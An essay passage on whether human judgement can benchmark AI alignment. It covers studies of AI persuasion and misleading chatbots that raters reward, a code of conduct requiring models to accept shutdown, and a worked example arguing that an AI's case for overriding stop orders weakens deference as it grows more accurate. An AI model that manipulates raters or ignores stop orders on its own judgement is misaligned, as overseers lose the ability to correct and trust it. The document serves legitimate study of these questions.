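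Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on political opinion, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions further than every group of humans:

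| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some of them later spent two four-hour sessions studying what the AI would have said in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

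The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI can supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the debaters who had studied it.

The most worrying finding for someone checking an AI's work is that people responded to inaccurate claims much as they did to accurate ones. Both kinds of claim were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people felt they had learned as much from one as from the other. Their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

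In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot told to argue for or against it. The chatbots could shift beliefs substantially in either direction. People whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative than did people whose chatbot argued against it. Training on those ratings would have rewarded the misleading chatbot.

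The same experiments suggest two remedies. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs. Both remedies require someone other than the person being misled to know what is true.

A study of ordinary chatbot use had much less alarming results. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did not tell them it was trying to persuade them. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic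 income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These are equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. The rarity of these mentions only partly explains the small effect. Even among people who heard the chatbot's case, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

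The researchers point out that their design could have made covert persuasion look stronger than it would be elsewhere, because they chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to keep using the chatbot. It could also have made persuasion look weaker, because they told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it specifically to persuade. Users still rated it as slightly more biased than the normal version and were a little less willing to recommend it, so a company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might lose customers. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the large effects measured in experiments also occur outside them.

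The two main studies are consistent, because one measures what happens once a persuasive conversation takes place and the other also measures how often such conversations take place. A person paid to judge an AI's answers is closer to the situation in the first study, because the developer has asked her to read the AI's case and she can't avoid persuasion by talking about something else. Knowing that the AI is trying to persuade her may not protect her either. People in Velez's open conversations rated the chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than people who had discussed a neutral topic did, and they still changed their minds.

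When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about elections a year away, but it does little to protect training, because raters record their choices within minutes and the reward model is trained on those choices even if the raters later change their minds.

Neither study asked people to grade an AI's work, and opinions about public policy may be easier to change than a surgeon's opinion of an operation. People judging AI output can also take precautions that the participants couldn't, such as consulting an independent expert or asking for a short answer with sources. But Recchia's participants had time and internet access, and their research mostly made them more confident in what GPT-4 had already told them.

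## The argument against human judgement as the benchmark

Developers who train a chatbot on people's choices and then hire people to check it are using human judgement as their *benchmark*, the standard against which they measure the AI's alignment. Since people reward flattery and can grow more confident in wrong answers as they research them, this looks like a mistake. But "human judgement" can stand for at least three standards:

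- **Likeness:** a well-aligned AI acts as people act.
- **Approval:** a well-aligned AI does what people approve of when they see it.
- **Informed approval:** a well-aligned AI does what people would approve of if they knew the facts and had thought carefully.

Suppose an AI runs Ruth's calendar. If we judge it by likeness, it should keep Tuesday evening free for television, because that is how she usually spends it. If we judge it by approval, it should book a stroll, because she thinks anything harder is dangerous. If we judge it by informed approval, it should perhaps book a running class for beginners, which she would welcome if she knew how rarely runners die.

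### Measuring alignment by likeness

People increasingly ask language models what goals to pursue, as well as how to pursue them. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose goals as people do. They judged the models by their likeness to people, and held that a fully aligned model should resemble people on average and vary as much as they do.

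The human data came from 175 people who had played a computer game about brewing potions. On each turn, a player chose one of six potions as her goal, picked two or four ingredients in order, and found out whether the recipe worked. After some practice, she had 144 turns to try any potion she liked. She then took a surprise test on all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes she could work out from the others. Players earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so those who made the effort did so mostly out of interest. Five models each played a text version of the game 50 times.

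People got 40% of their recipes right during free play and 64% in the test on the same six potions. They also spread their choices widely, with an average entropy of 1.67, close to the maximum of 1.79 (ln 6) for someone who picks all six potions equally often.

The models behaved differently from people, and from one another. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during free play but did worse in the test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and repeat it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to choosing goals as people do and had near-perfect scores on the six potions in the test, but its runs varied much less than people's. Even Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, matched people poorly. Telling models to reason step by step, or to act like the students who had taken part, made little difference.

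Newer models may behave differently, though Molinaro and colleagues found much the same with GPT-5.4 when it played the game on the screen that people had used. A more basic problem is that judging models by their likeness to people counts every difference as a failure. GPT-5 differed from people by neglecting most of the recipes, and Gemini by remembering them better. Someone who wanted to learn the recipes would call only GPT-5's difference a fault, and someone who just enjoyed succeeding might not object to either. Which differences matter depends on what the player is trying to achieve, and a comparison with other players doesn't show that. Molinaro and colleagues write that matching human goal selection "is not always desirable", and that the danger lies in ignoring how far models differ from people.

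Resemblance to people is the right standard when the AI's job is to stand in for them. Some psychologists try out experiments on models before they recruit participants. A model of how gym members will respond to a new contract should predict that they will skip as many sessions as they actually do.

### The argument

The case against human judgement as the benchmark has three premises and a conclusion:

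1. A well-aligned AI reliably serves correct goals.
2. Human conduct and judgement depart from those goals systematically.
3. A standard with systematic error cannot certify what it measures.
4. So human judgement cannot be the benchmark for a well-aligned AI.

The first premise is close to a definition. The evidence for the second is strong when people misjudge how to reach a goal or fail to act on it. It is weaker when the goal itself may be mistaken, because philosophers disagree about which goals are correct.

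An example shows why the third premise is plausible. Suppose a panel grades two AIs on 100 questions about exercise that each have two possible answers. The panel members are right about 80 of them but share Ruth's mistake about running on the other 20. One AI always gives the correct answer, and the other always gives the answer the panel believes.

| | Correct answers | Answers the panel approves of |
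|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 100 | 80 |
| AI that agrees with the panel | 80 | 100 |

The panel prefers the worse AI.

**Likeness** does not survive this argument. An AI that acted just as Ruth does would skip most of her exercise sessions.

Approval is a slightly better benchmark. If the panel approves all 100 of an AI's answers, we know only that at least 80 are right. But if it approves only 40 of a third AI's answers, it can be wrong about at most 20 of the 60 it rejected, so at least 40 of those are wrong. Flawed judges can therefore identify a bad AI, even though they can't confirm that an AI is good. This holds only if someone knows roughly how often the judges err and the judges see everything the AI does.

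It is much less clear that the argument defeats informed approval, because informed people would not make Ruth's mistake. If correct goals are the ones people would endorse with full information, informed approval always matches them. But if some goals are right whatever anyone thinks, informed people could approve of the wrong ones. A cruel person might know all the facts, think hard and still approve of cruelty, and some creeds forbid their followers to have the doubts that careful thought requires.

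But nobody can observe informed approval. Developers would have to estimate it from what real people say, or ask an AI to predict it and have real people check the prediction. Both methods reintroduce the errors of ordinary judgement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns against confusing the standard that makes a decision right with the procedure for reaching it. Informed approval may be a good definition of alignment, but developers still need a test they can run.

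### Correcting a flawed judge

The argument relies on human judgement to show that human judgement is flawed, since psychologists discovered biases by reasoning about other people's answers. If human judgement were worthless, nobody would have good grounds for believing the second premise. The argument can therefore rule out only the judgement of particular people at a particular time as the benchmark, not everything that people could work out together over time.

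People have corrected some serious errors in this way. How quickly they do so seems to depend on what they can check their judgements against. Buehler and colleagues could check their students' predictions against the calendar, but John Newton could not use a date or measurement to find out that he was wrong to trade in slaves, and more than thirty years passed between his voyages and his pamphlet. Developers who release a model every few months cannot wait that long to find out which of their raters' values are mistaken.

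An instrument with a known error can also be usable. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is fine for anyone who remembers to subtract two, so the third premise is false as it stands. It needs to be narrowed to the claim that a standard with *unknown* systematic error cannot certify what it measures.

How much this helps depends on what the developers know. Suppose they learn which 20 questions the panel gets wrong because of something like a vivid news story, but don't learn the right answers. They can drop those questions, and both AIs then score 80 out of 80. The panel no longer prefers the worse AI, but it can't tell the two apart either. To rank them correctly, the developers need the right answers to the 20 questions from a source other than the panel. Medical records can show how dangerous running is, but there is no comparable source for whether Ruth should care more about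 her health or her book.

Human raters' error, unlike a bathroom scale's, can change with what is being measured, because training an AI for approval can favour the faults that raters overlook. Raters may therefore make more errors when judging this year's model than developers measured last year.

### Accuracy and authority

Ruth's surgeon knows far more about knees than she does, but he may not operate without her consent. If she refuses an operation that would help her, she makes a mistake, but he still has to accept her refusal. Her judgement lacks *accuracy*, because it doesn't match the facts, but it has *authority*, because other people ought to abide by it.

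The argument against human judgement concerns only its accuracy. But the goals an AI ought to serve may also depend partly on who has the right to decide, which makes the first premise look less obvious. If they do, a well-aligned AI would sometimes have to go along with a wrong decision. Few people would call an AI well-aligned if it tricked Ruth into having the operation, even though the operation would help her knee.

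Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft for public consultation in September 2026, gives people this kind of authority over the company's models. The 37-page draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

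None of this requires the person who orders a stop to be right. If an engineer tells a model to stop because she has misread a chart, it should still stop. A rule like this can make sense even when the AI is the better judge. Suppose engineers give 100 orders to stop, 90 of them justified, and the AI can tell a justified order from a mistaken one 95% of the time. Suppose also that a needless stop loses 1 unit of work, and that carrying on when it should have stopped does as much harm as losing 20.

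| | Cost if the AI always stops | Cost if it follows its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 90 justified orders | 0 | 4.5 ignored × 20 = 90 |
| 10 mistaken orders | 10 obeyed × 1 = 10 | 0.5 obeyed × 1 = 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 90.5 |

The AI should defer to the engineers even though it judges better than they do, because its rare mistakes do so much damage. This reason for deferring weakens as AI improves. If the AI were right 99.9% of the time, following its own judgement would lead to a loss of only about 1.8 units. But someone would first need a benchmark to establish that it was that reliable.

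Ruth's right to refuse surgery has a different basis, since she would have it even if the surgeon were never wrong. It is harder to say whether a company's engineers have a similar right over a model that serves millions of people. Their control may be a sensible precaution rather than a right, and the company decides which humans have that control. The consultation gives the public some say in that decision, though the company can ignore the replies.

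Authority has limits. Newton lawfully commanded his ship, but nobody should have helped him use that command to transport slaves. Consent can also lose its force. If an AI got Ruth to agree to something by frightening her with stories about her neighbour, her agreement would not count for much.

### Norms for an AI's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different target. They think an AI should follow the norms that suit its social role, in place of anyone's preferences. A self-driving car should keep to the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. They suggest that a good assistant:

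- doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants, or that her wishes in one situation carry over to another
- admits that some choices are hard, and helps her to make them without pretending to know which option is best
- gives her values priority over her passing requests, and lets those values change without manipulating them
- respects other people, and refuses to harm them for her.

These norms give sensible results for Ruth. The assistant would tell her how rarely runners die, because she values her health and is acting on a false belief. It would not tell her whether to spend her remaining energy on exercise or on the history of her town. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say an assistant may allow some forms of drift, so it would not necessarily hold Ruth at sixty to what she wanted at fifty.

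They also think that developers already do something like this but describe it incorrectly. In RLHF, raters usually say which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful rather than which they personally like, much as a dog show judge applies the breed standard instead of choosing the dog she would take home. Their choices are then information about a norm, and developers can ask who is well placed to provide it. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a majority vote will label it harmless, so it may be better to ask the people it targets.

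This makes the raters' task easier, because it is easier to judge whether an assistant was honest than whether it made someone's life go better. But the norms still come from people, and the norms of a role can be terrible. By the standards of the slave trade in 1750, a good captain was one who delivered his captives alive and on time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that norms should come from a fair agreement among everyone affected, on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. This would rule out the slave trade's norms, since the captives could reasonably have rejected them. Where no real agreement exists, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept one that people would hypothetically reach.

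Someone then has to judge what is reasonable and what people would agree to if they met. This still relies on informed approval, but of rules instead of single answers. The proposal does have a stronger claim to authority, because people who have had a fair say in a rule have some reason to follow it even if it turns out not to be the best one, whereas a rater's opinion of a chatbot's answer gives nobody an obligation to follow it.

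### People as evidence

The AI researcher Alex Turner thinks alignment researchers have paid too little attention to human beings, flaws included, as evidence of how values form. People are the only generally intelligent creatures anyone can study, and many come to care about things outside themselves. Most people love their families, for example, although their genes can't contain a description of those relatives. Some process must turn a child's fairly crude rewards, such as food and comfort, into concern for specific people. Turner argues that researchers who understood this process might be able to produce something like it in a machine.

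Critics doubt that human kindness would carry over to someone with far more power than everyone else. People are roughly equal in power, which gives them a reason to treat one another decently, and they often treat weaker creatures badly, as in factory farming. A person who had held absolute power since childhood might not care about anybody. Turner's defenders point to parents, who have enormous power over small children and mostly love them, and to people who give up meat for the animals' sake. They also find the variation among people encouraging. Finding the kindest person in a thousand takes only about ten halvings of the group, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If so little selection makes a large difference, further selection may produce much more kindness.

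Another criticism is that evolution gave people empathy, and an AI will not evolve in the same way. Turner replies that engineers built aeroplanes without breeding them for flight. That seems right, but engineers did have to understand how wings work, and when Turner made his case nobody could explain the growth of human values in nearly as much detail. A third worry is that a more powerful AI might find ways to get what it enjoys without doing what its designers wanted, just as people who gained more control over their surroundings used contraception to enjoy sex without having children.

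Even if Turner is right, his claim doesn't show that human judgement is a suitable benchmark, and his argument doesn't depend on its being one. Birds were good evidence that heavy things can fly, but they aren't the standard for certifying airliners.

### Could a machine check a goal?

In mathematics, people no longer have to be the judges of every step. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which he had found with the AI system Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, and nobody could check it by reading it. But Alpöge released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A day later, a joint statement in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct on four grounds:

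1. The statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid, according to several independent checking programs.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the main theorems depend on only three standard axioms, and that one of the independent checkers accepted the whole proof in less than half an hour. Such a program isn't subject to confirmation bias or fatigue, even after a million lines. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody had yet understood the proof, although its correctness was no longer in much doubt.

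Computers checked the last three grounds, but not the first. Experts in Lean and number theory had to confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be useless. The statement was in Lean's mathematical library before Alpöge released his proof, so he could not have worded it to suit himself. People also chose the axioms, so they still supplied the standard, but it was short, public and settled in advance.

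Parts of the reasoning about goals could work like this. A program can check whether Ruth's preferences run in a circle, or whether she thinks her whole plan more likely to succeed than one of its steps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also describes systems that work out which of a set of arguments stand. Suppose that there are three:

- **A:** Ruth should take up running, because it would keep her healthy.
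- **B:** Running is too dangerous at her age, which would defeat A.
- **C:** Very few people die while running, which would defeat B.

The usual rule is to accept an argument if accepted arguments defeat every argument that defeats it. Nothing here defeats C, so C is accepted. C defeats B, the only argument that defeats A, so A is accepted too. A computer could apply this rule to thousands of arguments without losing track or being influenced by the memory of a neighbour.

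But the program would rely on people for the claim that few runners die, and for the judgement that this is enough to defeat B. It would also have trouble with arguments that defeat each other. Suppose one argument is that Ruth should exercise because health matters most at her age, and another is that she should write her book because she has little time left. The program can report that either position is defensible as long as she doesn't hold both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it should stop there and not choose between them.

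Ruth's goal has no precise statement like that of the Riemann hypothesis. "Ruth stays healthy" is too vague for a computer to check, and 10,000 steps a day is only a proxy. Experts could examine the wording for years, as they do with mathematical definitions, but they would be trying to agree on what a good old age is, and people who fully understand that question still disagree.

Rules about what an AI must not do are easier to write down. A program could confirm that Ruth's assistant never sent her medical records to her insurer, never spent more than she allowed and stopped whenever she told it to. The program would check the assistant's conduct against limits Ruth had the authority to set, whether or not she set them wisely.
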